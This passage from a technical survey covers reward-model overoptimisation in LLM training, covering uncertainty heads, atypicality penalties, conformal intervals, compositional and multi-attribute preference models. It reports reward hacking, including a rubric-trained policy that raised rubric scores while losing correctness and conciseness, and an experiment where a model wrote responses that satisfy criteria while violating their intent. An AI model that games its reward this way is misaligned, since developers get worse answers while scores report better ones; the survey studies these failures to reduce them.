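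The width of this Gaussian depends on how sharply the penalised loss curves at its minimum. In a direction where the loss rises steeply, only a narrow range of weights fits the data. A matrix called the Hessian contains the curvature in every direction:

H = Σ p(1 − p)·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + (1/τ²)·I.

The sum runs over the comparisons, p is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, and I is the identity matrix. Each comparison adds information along the direction in which its two responses differ. It adds the most when the model rates them about equally. The uncertainty of a response's score is then

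u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For example, an internal vector might have two entries, the length of a response and the amount of computer code in it. In 400 comparisons the responses differ only by one unit of length, and in another 12 they differ only by one unit of code. For simplicity, p is 0.5 throughout and τ is 1. Each comparison contributes 0.25, so H has 101 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with one unit of length and no code has an uncertainty of 1/√101, or 0.10. A response with one unit of code and no length has an uncertainty of 1/√4, or 0.50. The second is five times as uncertain because the responses differ in code in so few comparisons.

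*RewardUQ* drops the factor p(1 − p), following earlier work on choosing which comparisons to label, because this makes H easier to update as new comparisons arrive. The factor is at most 0.25, so dropping it makes the data look at least four times as informative as they are. In the example, the uncertainties fall from 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.05 and 0.28. Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant can correct their overall size, but not their relative sizes in different directions.

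The formula can also include uncertainty that doesn't affect a choice. Two responses that each contain three units of code, but differ in length by one unit, both have an uncertainty of about 1.5. The uncertain effect of the code is the same for both, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Applying the formula to the difference between their vectors gives only 0.10. Best-of-n sampling needs the uncertainty of such differences, and penalizing each response's own uncertainty can lead to a worse choice.

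The method needs only one pass through the backbone and one extra matrix. But if the model learns a shortcut, the uncertainty can be too small to correct for the shortcut, as with an ensemble. In the earlier toy example, where all of a thousand comparisons favoured the longer response, the best weight on length was 5.2, and the Bayesian head gives that weight an uncertainty of about 0.4. A response with L units of extra length scores 5.2·L with an uncertainty of about 0.4·L, so subtracting the uncertainty from the score still leaves a reward of about 4.8 for every added unit.

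The calculation also takes the backbone's representation as given. If an unusual response produces an ordinary internal vector, its score gets a low uncertainty.

### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian head with small neural-network heads, adapters and a method based on dropout. The dropout method uses a policy trained with DPO and scores each response by how much more probable the training has made it. It computes this score several times, each time setting a different random selection of the internal vector's entries to zero just before the last layer. The standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate.

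Each method gives an interval around a response's score, and the researchers call a method confident about a pair if the two intervals don't overlap. They combine accuracy and confidence into one number. With A for accuracy, C for the share of pairs ranked confidently and correctly, and F for the share ranked confidently and wrongly, the number is

C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − F / ((1 − A) + 0.2A).

A method that ranks 80% of pairs correctly gets 0.58 if C is 60% and F is 5%, but 0.40 if it is confident about every pair.

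The researchers tuned the methods on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, trained them on that dataset and two others, with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on the first RewardBench. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the small neural-network heads beat it on the dataset used for tuning. Both methods leave the backbone unchanged, and both did worse than adapters and dropout when the backbone was an ordinary language model instead of a preference model. That makes sense for a Bayesian head, which can measure uncertainty only about features that the internal vector contains.

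The starting model and its size mattered more than the method, so the best low-compute improvement may be to start from a better model, whether or not the developer wants uncertainty estimates.

The methods were similarly well calibrated. Their stated probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds of their intervals by less than 0.01. Wide intervals can keep the second error low, because it counts a bound only when it lies on the wrong side of the observed frequency. An interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The combined number above guards against this, because methods with very wide intervals are never confident.

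The comparison leaves out policy training to measure the quality of the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. So it doesn't test whether a policy trained against the better estimates would exploit its preference model less.

### Penalising atypical responses

Ensembles and Bayesian heads respond to gaps in the preference data. A detector could instead look for unusual responses, whether or not reward estimates for them differ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts an idea from agents that explore unfamiliar environments. Such an agent trains a network to predict something about the situations it meets, and is rewarded for prediction errors because they indicate novelty. Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error from the reward instead.

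Their target is the internal state T that the first ten layers of the preference model produce for a response. A small network P learns to reproduce this state for ordinary responses, sampled from the policy on school mathematics problems. The training needs prompts but no preference labels. Best-of-n sampling then uses the score

r(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

For a typical response the prediction is accurate and the penalty small. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the score.

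Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and scored them with an OpenAssistant preference model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512. They trained the network P using only prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems.

| Test | Preference model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
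|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty clearly limited overoptimisation. But on both harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the preference model and picking the most typical response. The preference model did more harm than good on those tests, so the results show that the penalty limits the damage from a bad preference model, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would help a good one.

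Some of the gain also seems to come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the preference model ranked a long wrong answer without this marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that many responses to easy problems contained the right answer in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. Filtering them out would raise accuracy only if the scoring counted them as errors.

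The penalty helped much less when P predicted the output of a random network instead of the preference model's internal state, and accuracy at 512 draws was never above 74.9%. Larger versions of P reproduced the internal state more accurately but selected worse responses, possibly because they predicted the state for unusual responses too well for the error to stand out.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. In that setting, true quality depends only on certain directions of the internal vector. The preference model is wrong only in the other directions, and the predictor is accurate only in the directions that determine quality. As the number of draws grows, the response chosen with the penalty comes arbitrarily close to the best response in relative terms, while the one chosen by ordinary best-of-n does not. The proof excludes the shortcuts that appear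 in ordinary responses.

The penalty could therefore catch some shared errors but not others. Suppose ordinary answers have 100 to 300 words and every member of an ensemble overrates length. They would all give a 2,000-word answer a high score, but it would probably also get a large penalty, because P has never processed anything like it. P has processed plenty of 300-word answers, though, so it wouldn't penalise one for being padded.

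The penalty also can't distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones, so with a strong penalty, best-of-n sampling will tend to reject original solutions along with exploits. All of the tests used best-of-n sampling from an unchanged policy. Reinforcement learning could teach a policy to produce responses that P happens to predict well, just as it finds the weaknesses of a preference model.

### Intervals from human ratings

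Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, and the median serves as the score. For the 90% quantile, for instance, the training loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so the average loss is smallest at the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

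The quantiles divide the rating scale into bands that should each contain the same share of ratings. Conformal calibration determines how many neighbouring bands an interval needs. For any given number of bands, the interval is the narrowest run of that length. Pan and colleagues find the smallest number whose interval contains the actual rating for each response in a held-out set. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest of these numbers for every new response. If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true rating on average, even if the predicted quantiles are poor.

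They intend the intervals for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Standard GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The new method also multiplies the result for response i by

s² / (s² + n_i²),

where n_i² is the noise variance implied by the width of the interval and s² is the variance of the scores after subtracting the average noise. If s² is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence on the policy, and one with 16 keeps 20%. A wide interval brings the policy's update close to zero but doesn't turn a reward into a penalty.

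Pan and colleagues appear to make a mistake when they convert interval width to noise. If the noise is Gaussian, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but they divide the full width by 1.645. This doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance, so responses lose more influence than intended.

The method also solves only part of the problem it is meant to address. In the paper's illustration, a wordy response gets an undeserved score of 20 and a good one gets 8. The wordy response raises the group's average to 9, so the policy learns to avoid the good one. The method gives the wordy response less weight, so the policy learns little from it. But the method computes the average without these weights, so the average stays at 9 and the good response still counts as worse than average.

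To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues kept the half of each test set with the narrowest ones and measured how well the model predicted the ratings. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in that half. An ensemble explained 39.5% of the variance in the half it was most certain about, and the best alternative explained 52.7%. The new method also outperformed the ensemble on a general dataset (79.4% against 63.2%) and on ratings of how harmful a response is (98.5% against 88.1%). However, the methods selected different responses, and explaining a large share of the variance is easier when the selected ratings vary widely. Mean squared error avoids this problem, and on HelpSteer the new method's error was only slightly lower than the best alternative's (0.387 against 0.396).

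The intervals offer less protection than the coverage guarantee suggests for responses far from the training data. Their width reflects how much ratings vary among similar training responses, so they are wide where raters disagree, even if the model has plenty of data there. For distant responses, the predicted quantiles are extrapolations, just like an ordinary score. If longer answers always received higher ratings in the training data, the model can raise all its quantiles together as length grows, and the interval stays narrow.

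Selecting the highest-scoring response breaks the guarantee even when the responses are of the same kind as before. Suppose that 5% of ordinary responses have a true rating below their interval. Among 64 independent draws, the chance that at least one is overrated in this way is 96%, and best-of-n sampling favours those responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable. They claim a reduction in reward hacking in the abstract, but their reported experiments don't train a policy.

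## Scoring named features and weighting them: compositional preference models

In a compositional preference model, developers choose beforehand which features can affect a response's score. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. A language model rates each response on the chosen features, and the human comparisons determine only how much each rating counts. Ensembles and uncertainty estimates, by contrast, let a preference model use any feature of the text that helps it fit the comparisons.

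### From a list of features to a score

The method starts with a list. Go and colleagues chose thirteen features, which cover whether a response:

- is helpful, specific, relevant, factually correct and detailed enough
- is easy to understand, and easy to read without being too technical
- understands the user's intent, and takes account of the user's context and individual preferences
- is biased, repetitive or too long

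For each feature, a language model (the scorer) is prompted to rate the response from 1 to 10 and output only the number. Higher ratings are always better, so a response that gets 10 for "too long" isn't too long. Go and colleagues added a fourteenth feature, the length of the response, because it helped on one of their datasets. This feature doesn't need a scorer.

They then standardise each feature, subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. For each comparison, they take the difference between the two responses' standardised scores, and a logistic regression on these differences predicts which response the annotator preferred. Write f_c(x, y) for the standardised score on feature c and λ_c for its weight. The model is

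P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( Σ λ_c·[ f_c(x, y⁺) − f_c(x, y⁻) ] ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score r(x, y) = Σ λ_c·f_c(x, y). Training adjusts only the fourteen weights and leaves the scorer fixed. A penalty on either the squared weights or their absolute values keeps the weights small, and the absolute-value penalty can set some of them to exactly zero. Go and colleagues chose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for testing.

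For example, take three features with weights of 0.6 for helpful, 0.3 for detailed and −0.2 for too long. The last weight is negative because a high score in this example means the response is too long. Response A scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 on these features, and response B scores 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

- A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.75
- B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.20

The difference is 0.55, so the model gives A a 0.63 probability of winning. A developer can also see that B's length lowers its score by 0.40 points, and that without this penalty A's probability would be only 0.54.

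The method needs thirteen calls to the scorer for every response. Scoring 256 responses to each of 100 prompts takes 332,800 calls, and Go and colleagues tested their GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because they lacked the compute to go further.

Later methods obtain the scores or the weights differently. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model judge which of two options has more of a given quality, with about 30 comparisons per option. It presents each pair in both orders and keeps only the verdicts that agree. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these verdicts gives the feature scores, which should drift less than if the language model rated each option separately. Many recent methods, including the one in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), instead ask a language model how important each criterion is and use the answers as weights. These weights can't overfit a preference dataset,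 but they reflect the language model's priorities, which may differ from the annotators'.

### The prior that the list expresses

Scoring only the listed features means assuming that every other feature has a weight of exactly zero. In the Gaussian prior described earlier, this sets τ = 0 for those features, so no amount of data can change their weights. For example, a compositional model can't learn to recognise which language model wrote a response unless that language model's style affects the ratings.

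The formula also assumes that each feature has a straight-line effect, independent of the others. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared models that relax these assumptions, using ten feature scorers and 2,000 examples. A model with a separate curve for each feature explained 57.5% of the variance in the target ratings. A small neural network, which can also capture interactions between features, explained 57.8%, so treating the features as independent made almost no difference. A plain average of the ten scores, rescaled by a linear regression to match the ratings, explained 54.4%. The comparison left out a weighted sum, which would probably fall between 54.4% and 57.5%. Assuming straight-line effects should therefore lose little accuracy, but separate weights may not gain much over an average. The ratings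 came from a language model playing fourteen characters, such as a child and a professor, so the result may not hold for people.

The weights are also the same for every prompt, which is harder to defend. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts the reasons for people's preferences into 21 categories, whose frequencies differ between topics such as computer science and the arts.

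The list of features is a weak prior in two respects, though. It doesn't fix the direction of any effect, so the regression can give a desirable feature a negative weight. It also includes length, the best-known shortcut, so the regression can still learn to reward length for its own sake.

### Two models trained on separate data

Go and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues also studied, and SHP contains pairs of replies to Reddit posts. They used two models as scorers, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL into a standard preference model, so they could compare it with a compositional model that used the same underlying model.

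The first experiment used two models of each kind, A and B, trained on disjoint sets of 10,000 comparisons. A smaller Flan-T5 wrote up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and B scored the response that A had scored highest. If A chose a response because of a quirk in its own training data, B should score it lower. The gap between A's and B's scores was much smaller for the compositional models than for the standard ones. The contrast was greater with less data. Compositional models agreed well with each other from about 500 comparisons, while standard models agreed poorly.

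Go and colleagues attribute this to the small number of coefficients, and a rough calculation supports them. When predicted probabilities are near 50%, each comparison adds about a quarter of its squared feature differences to the Hessian, the matrix behind the Bayesian linear head. For k weights and N comparisons, the variance of the predicted score difference, averaged over pairs like those in the training data, is then about

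4k/N.

With 14 weights and 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.07, which is small compared with the difference of 0.55 in the worked example. With 500 comparisons, it is 0.33 before the penalty reduces it. Correlations between the features don't change this average.

But agreement between A and B is evidence only about errors that one model makes and the other doesn't. Both models use the same scorer and the same feature list, so they share any errors that come from these. For example, two models that scored responses by length alone, with the same fixed weight, would agree perfectly and still be bad preference models. Having only fourteen coefficients can explain why the scores are stable, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

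Even the stability isn't guaranteed. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment. It used GPT-4 to score the same fourteen features, as a baseline for features found automatically. On HH-RLHF, models trained on disjoint data stayed close together except at high n. On SHP, they diverged once n reached about four, and the most stable model had only five features. The paper attributes this to the high variance among SHP's comparisons, which lets models with more features fit noise. The formula above suggests the same explanation. Sampling error depends on k and N but not on how well the features predict preference, so it makes up more of the score when they predict preference weakly.

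### Agreement with other preference models

The next two experiments used two public preference models, each trained on a large collection of data, one including HH-RLHF and the other SHP. In the first experiment, these models served as references. Go and colleagues took the response that each reference scored highest among n responses and checked how far the other models' scores fell behind as n grew. The compositional models stayed closer to the references than the standard model did. The references were trained on much more data and should generalise better. But they were trained partly on the same datasets as the other models, so some of the agreement could come from shared shortcuts.

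Go and colleagues then used the same two models as gold models in a best-of-n test of overoptimisation. They averaged the proxy scores and the gold scores separately at each n and calculated the rank correlation between the two series. The correlation is 1 if the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does.

| Proxy | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 (n up to 16) | 0.997 | 0.981 |
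| Compositional, Flan-T5 (n up to 256) | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard (n up to 256) | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others, because n = 16 is 1.8 nats from the starting policy and n = 256 is about 4.5. The other two rows are a fair comparison and clearly favour the compositional model, especially on SHP, where the standard model's gold score hardly tracked its proxy score. The gold model for HH-RLHF came from OpenAssistant, and an older OpenAssistant model that Fein and colleagues tested usually ranked padded answers first. If the gold model has the same bias, a proxy with length among its features can look robust because it shares that bias.

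### Win rates

Finally, Go and colleagues had each preference model choose the best of 16 responses, then used Claude 2 to compare that choice with a random one from the same 16. The table gives the win rates with standard errors, except for the GPT-3.5 version, which they ran only once.

| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 74.2% ± 3.4 | 58.0% ± 4.5 |
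| Standard | 58.8% ± 3.0 | 56.4% ± 3.7 |
| Reference | 82.9% ± 5.0 | 61.9% ± 6.0 |

The GPT-3.5 version beat the standard model on both datasets, but it also uses a much stronger language model, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the scorer. The scorer clearly matters, since Go and colleagues found that win rates rose steadily as the Flan-T5 scorer grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

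With the same underlying model, the compositional version gained 15.4 points on HH-RLHF, more than three times the combined standard error. On SHP it gained 1.6 points with a combined standard error of 5.8, which is no evidence of a difference. These standard errors come from repeatedly sampling responses and don't include variation between training runs.

Splitting preference into features probably accounts for little of the HH-RLHF gain. Flan-T5 prompted for helpfulness alone won 70.7% of the time, so one prompt supplies about three-quarters of the 15.4 points. With a single feature, any positive weight gives the same ranking, so this model uses practically nothing from the human comparisons. Six features won 75.4% and all fourteen won 74.2%, but given the errors, neither is distinguishable from 70.7%. Go and colleagues suggest that the preference dataset was too small for the standard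 model, whereas a prompted model draws on what it had already learned. The reference models, which are ordinary preference models with more training data, fit this explanation, since the one for HH-RLHF did about as well as the GPT-3.5 version.

The choice of judge is another weakness, which Go and colleagues acknowledge. They used Claude because it had played no part in the scoring, but a model from a different developer isn't an independent judge. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three recent language models agreed with people on 68 to 70.5% of comparisons and with one another on about 82%. Claude was also told to rate the responses' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. All four are on the feature list, and three of them (helpfulness, detail and factuality) had the largest weights in the GPT-3.5 version on HH-RLHF,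 so Claude was in effect judging responses on the same features the compositional model had used to select them.

With GPT-4 as the scorer and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Bravansky and colleagues got a win rate of 81% on HH-RLHF for the original features, the same as in 2023, but only 56.2% on SHP, down from 67.2%. The drop could come from the new judge, but the earlier SHP result was a single run and may have been lucky. The models ranked 68.9% of test comparisons correctly on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of obtaining criteria, and the best set reached about 70% accuracy across four preference datasets. Neither study included a standard preference model, so it is still unknown whether a compositional model beats a standard one built on a current backbone.

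### What the weights reveal

The order of the weights is only weakly consistent between the two scorers, though Go and colleagues describe it as generally consistent and present the weights as an explanation of what people prefer. Detail and factuality ranked second and third with both scorers, but the rank correlation over all fourteen weights is about 0.27. Helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5 (0.246) and almost none with Flan-T5 (0.037). Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5.

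The negative weight for readability probably reflects overlap between features rather than a dislike of readable answers. Many of the features overlap, and when two of them rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their weights much better than each weight alone. With Flan-T5, "easy to understand" has a weight of 0.124, which almost exactly cancels the weight for readability. The total score can be sound on ordinary responses even when the individual weights make no sense, but a policy could then raise its score by writing text that is rated easy to understand but not readable.

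### When a reason for preference is missing

If people care about a feature that isn't on the list, the regression gives part of its weight to listed features that correlate with it. Suppose people value detail at 0.3 and genuine sources at 0.4, but the list contains only detail. If each extra unit of detail in the data usually comes with an extra half unit of sources, the fitted weight on detail is about 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. This reduces accuracy little on ordinary responses. But a policy that adds one unit of detail and drops one unit of sources raises its score by 0.5, while its true quality changes by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

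*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a more general proof for a system whose score increases with some of the attributes that people value and ignores the rest, when all the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation converges, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Real optimisation usually stops well before that, and not all qualities of a text compete, since a short answer can be both accurate and polite. Length is one resource that qualities do compete for, because each added detail makes an answer less concise.

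Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a language model decided whether the response met each criterion. After the policy was trained on the medical questions with a strong scorer, three leading language models preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

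The likely cause is that criteria for things a response should contain carried 90.2% of the weight. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the judges are language models, which may themselves be biased toward certain lengths. But the same three models gave opposite results with and without the rubric, so the rubric caused the difference.

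The fitted weights offer less protection than the 2023 list of features suggests. The list includes relevance, repetition and excessive length, but on HH-RLHF, "not too long" had a weight of 0.016 with GPT-3.5 and 0.081 with Flan-T5, compared with 0.235 and 0.244 for detail. Length itself had a positive weight with both models. The regression can learn to penalize excessive length only from comparisons that include overlong responses. If the dataset has few of them, the weight stays small, and the policy can keep making responses longer to add detail.

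*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring the policy on a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This may make individual criteria harder to exploit. But the average score over random subsets is close to the score on the full list, so the method can't make up for a criterion missing from the list.

### When the scorer is biased

Even with a complete list of features, the preference model depends on the scorer's ratings, and examples that Go and colleagues published show GPT-3.5 making mistakes as the scorer. One response to a question about the Mona Lisa attributed the painting to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century" and continued for two more sentences. GPT-3.5 rated its factuality 0.28 standard deviations above average, but rated a one-sentence answer that attributed the painting to Bernini 0.85 below average. Both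 attributions are false. The longer response also got a much higher rating for detail, which may have influenced its factuality rating.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression affects ratings that are supposed to be separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in essay scores from twelve language models. The models showed more of it than one group of trained human raters and about as much as another. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the calibration. The same human raters' scores gave 0.00 to 0.26 with one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

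A halo effect matters because the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. The thirteen weights on GPT-3.5's ratings sum to 1.18, so an overall impression that raises every rating by half a standard deviation adds 0.59 points to the score, more than the whole difference in the worked example. If each rating had an independent error of that size, the errors would partly cancel and typically change the score by 0.23 points. Asking more questions, like adding members to an ensemble, reduces the effect of independent errors but not shared ones.

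Optimisation can also make scorer errors more common. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the scorer judged the policy to have newly satisfied, and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weaker scorer made about seven times as many of these errors, but both scorers made similar kinds, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. A better scorer therefore reduces the problem considerably, but combining several scorers may help less than their number suggests, because they can share the same kinds of error.

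Rewording the criteria can help too. Roy and colleagues had a language model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. After they revised the criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward, the success rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between scorers did not predict how easily a set of criteria could be exploited, presumably because scorers can share the same misreading.

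Human comparisons can correct some biases. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats a language model's hidden score as a multiple of the human one plus a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length. Fitting those weights to human judgements makes it possible to subtract the bias. The regression in the 2023 model can also correct for length bias by giving the length feature a negative weight if the scorer overrates long answers and people don't. On HH-RLHF, however, the weights on length were positive with both scorers, so the regression added to the reward for length. Human comparisons can't correct a bias that the annotators share, or one that no measured feature captures.

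## Learning the features instead of choosing them by hand

A hand-made list of features leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of, and a policy can get worse on the missing features without its score dropping. Researchers have tried to build better lists from human ratings, from the preference data, and from criteria written for each task. A method that fixes less before fitting the comparisons has a weaker prior and leaves more room for overfitting.

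### Features from ratings

Some datasets contain ratings of individual responses on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers usually convert these ratings into comparisons, which loses information because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the ratings. Their preference model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes of a response and combines the predictions into one score.

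The attributes come from eight datasets and include honesty, verbosity, safety and code readability. Helpfulness appears twice because two of the datasets used different raters with different instructions. HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 people, while those in UltraFeedback, which is about seven times as large, came from GPT-4.

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary preference model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, which stays frozen. A linear regression predicts each attribute from the backbone's internal vector. Another small network, the gate, reads the internal vector of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which sum to 1. A mathematics question might get most of its weight on correctness, and a dangerous request on safety. Write a_i(x, y) for the predicted attributes and g_i(x) for the weights. Before a correction for length, the score is

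r(x, y) = Σ g_i(x)·a_i(x, y).

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million comparisons.

The gate has about 6.3 million weights, compared with fourteen for the hand-made list, so this prior is looser than its 19 attributes suggest. But the gate never receives the response, so it can't adapt to a response's quirks. For any one prompt, the score is a linear function of the internal vector, as in an ordinary preference model, except that the weights of that function must be a mixture of the 19 attribute directions.

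Most of the attributes turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. Since the gate can't use negative weights, the score would have inherited this preference for long answers. The researchers therefore replaced each attribute with

a_i′ = a_i − λ_i·v,

where v is the predicted verbosity rating. They chose λ_i to make the rank correlation between a_i′ and v zero across UltraFeedback.

Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A short answer with a helpfulness of 0.60 and a verbosity of 0.2 scores 0.50 after the correction, while a padded answer with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a verbosity of 0.6 scores 0.40, so the short answer now ranks first. But a long answer with a helpfulness of 0.78 and a verbosity of 0.6 scores 0.48, so it also ranks below the short answer, even if the extra length made it more helpful.

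A score that is uncorrelated with length across a dataset can still be correlated with it on particular kinds of prompt. Corrected helpfulness might still rise with length on how-to questions and fall with length on factual ones. If the gate gives most weight to helpfulness on how-to questions and to correctness on factual ones, the combined score can rise with length again. A policy trained against ArmoRM may also produce responses unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the chosen λ may be wrong for them.

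On the first RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the preference model it was built on and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It gained most on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1), and lost a little on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). The paper reports no results for ArmoRM without the gate or the length correction, or for an ordinary model trained on the same additional data, so the source of the gain is unclear. The gate's training data included 80,000 comparisons about steps in mathematical reasoning, which could explain part of the improvement on reasoning. The researchers didn't train a policy against ArmoRM.

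ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, an ordinary preference model of the same size, scores 71.8. Using attributes therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage, but this comparison doesn't show that they lower the score, because the two models had different training data.

*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying the internals of preference models, compared ArmoRM with the same Skywork model. On average, the scores of the two responses in a pair differed by 4 to 10 points for Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. With a KL penalty of 0.05, a difference of 5 points multiplies a response's relative odds by e^100 at the optimum, while a difference of 0.05 multiplies them by only 2.7. Developers who switch to a model like ArmoRM therefore have to retune the KL penalty, and would have to rescale its scores before averaging them with an ordinary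 model's.

### Features that a language model proposes

Bravansky and colleagues, who also tested the hand-made list, had GPT-4o propose the features instead. It compared each of 1,000 responses with five others and listed five features that set that response apart. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped features found in fewer than 5% of the responses. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the features present in each response and measured how well it predicted the response's text. They selected up to 50 features, each time adding the one that most improved these predictions.

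This procedure ignores which response won a comparison, so it can't pick a feature just because it fits the annotators' choices. It still depends partly on preference labels, because the researchers drew all 1,000 texts from preferred responses. GPT-4 then rated responses on each feature, and a regression fitted one weight per feature, as in a compositional model.

| Features | HH-RLHF, accuracy | HH-RLHF, win rate | SHP, accuracy | SHP, win rate |
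|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-made | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 proposed | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 proposed | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 proposed | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On HH-RLHF, even 50 proposed features were slightly less accurate than the fourteen hand-made ones. One possible reason is that the proposed features were selected for how well they predict a response's text. A response's topic is very useful for that, but both responses to a prompt usually share a topic, so the feature cancels out when a preference model compares them.

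More features gave higher accuracy on both datasets, but not higher win rates in best-of-n sampling. On SHP, the most accurate model had the lowest win rate. The table gives no standard errors, but similar win rates in the 2023 study had standard errors of about 4 points, so the drop from 68.5% to 55% is probably more than noise. A longer list of features is a weaker prior, and the extra features may have improved accuracy on held-out pairs while leading the model to select worse responses.

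### Sparse autoencoders

It is also possible to search for features in the vectors that represent texts inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector x as the sum of a few directions from a large collection. It computes

z = TopK( W_enc·(x − b) )
x̂ = W_dec·z + b,

where TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to make the squared distance between x and x̂ as small as possible. With K = 2, for instance, the network might describe one vector as b plus 1.5 times direction 7 plus 0.4 times direction 19. Because it can use so few directions at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to a single property that people can recognise.

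Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to differences between responses, which avoids the problem of shared topics. Their method has three steps:

- An embedding model turns each response into a vector. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features of the differences between the vectors in a pair, of which four are active on average.
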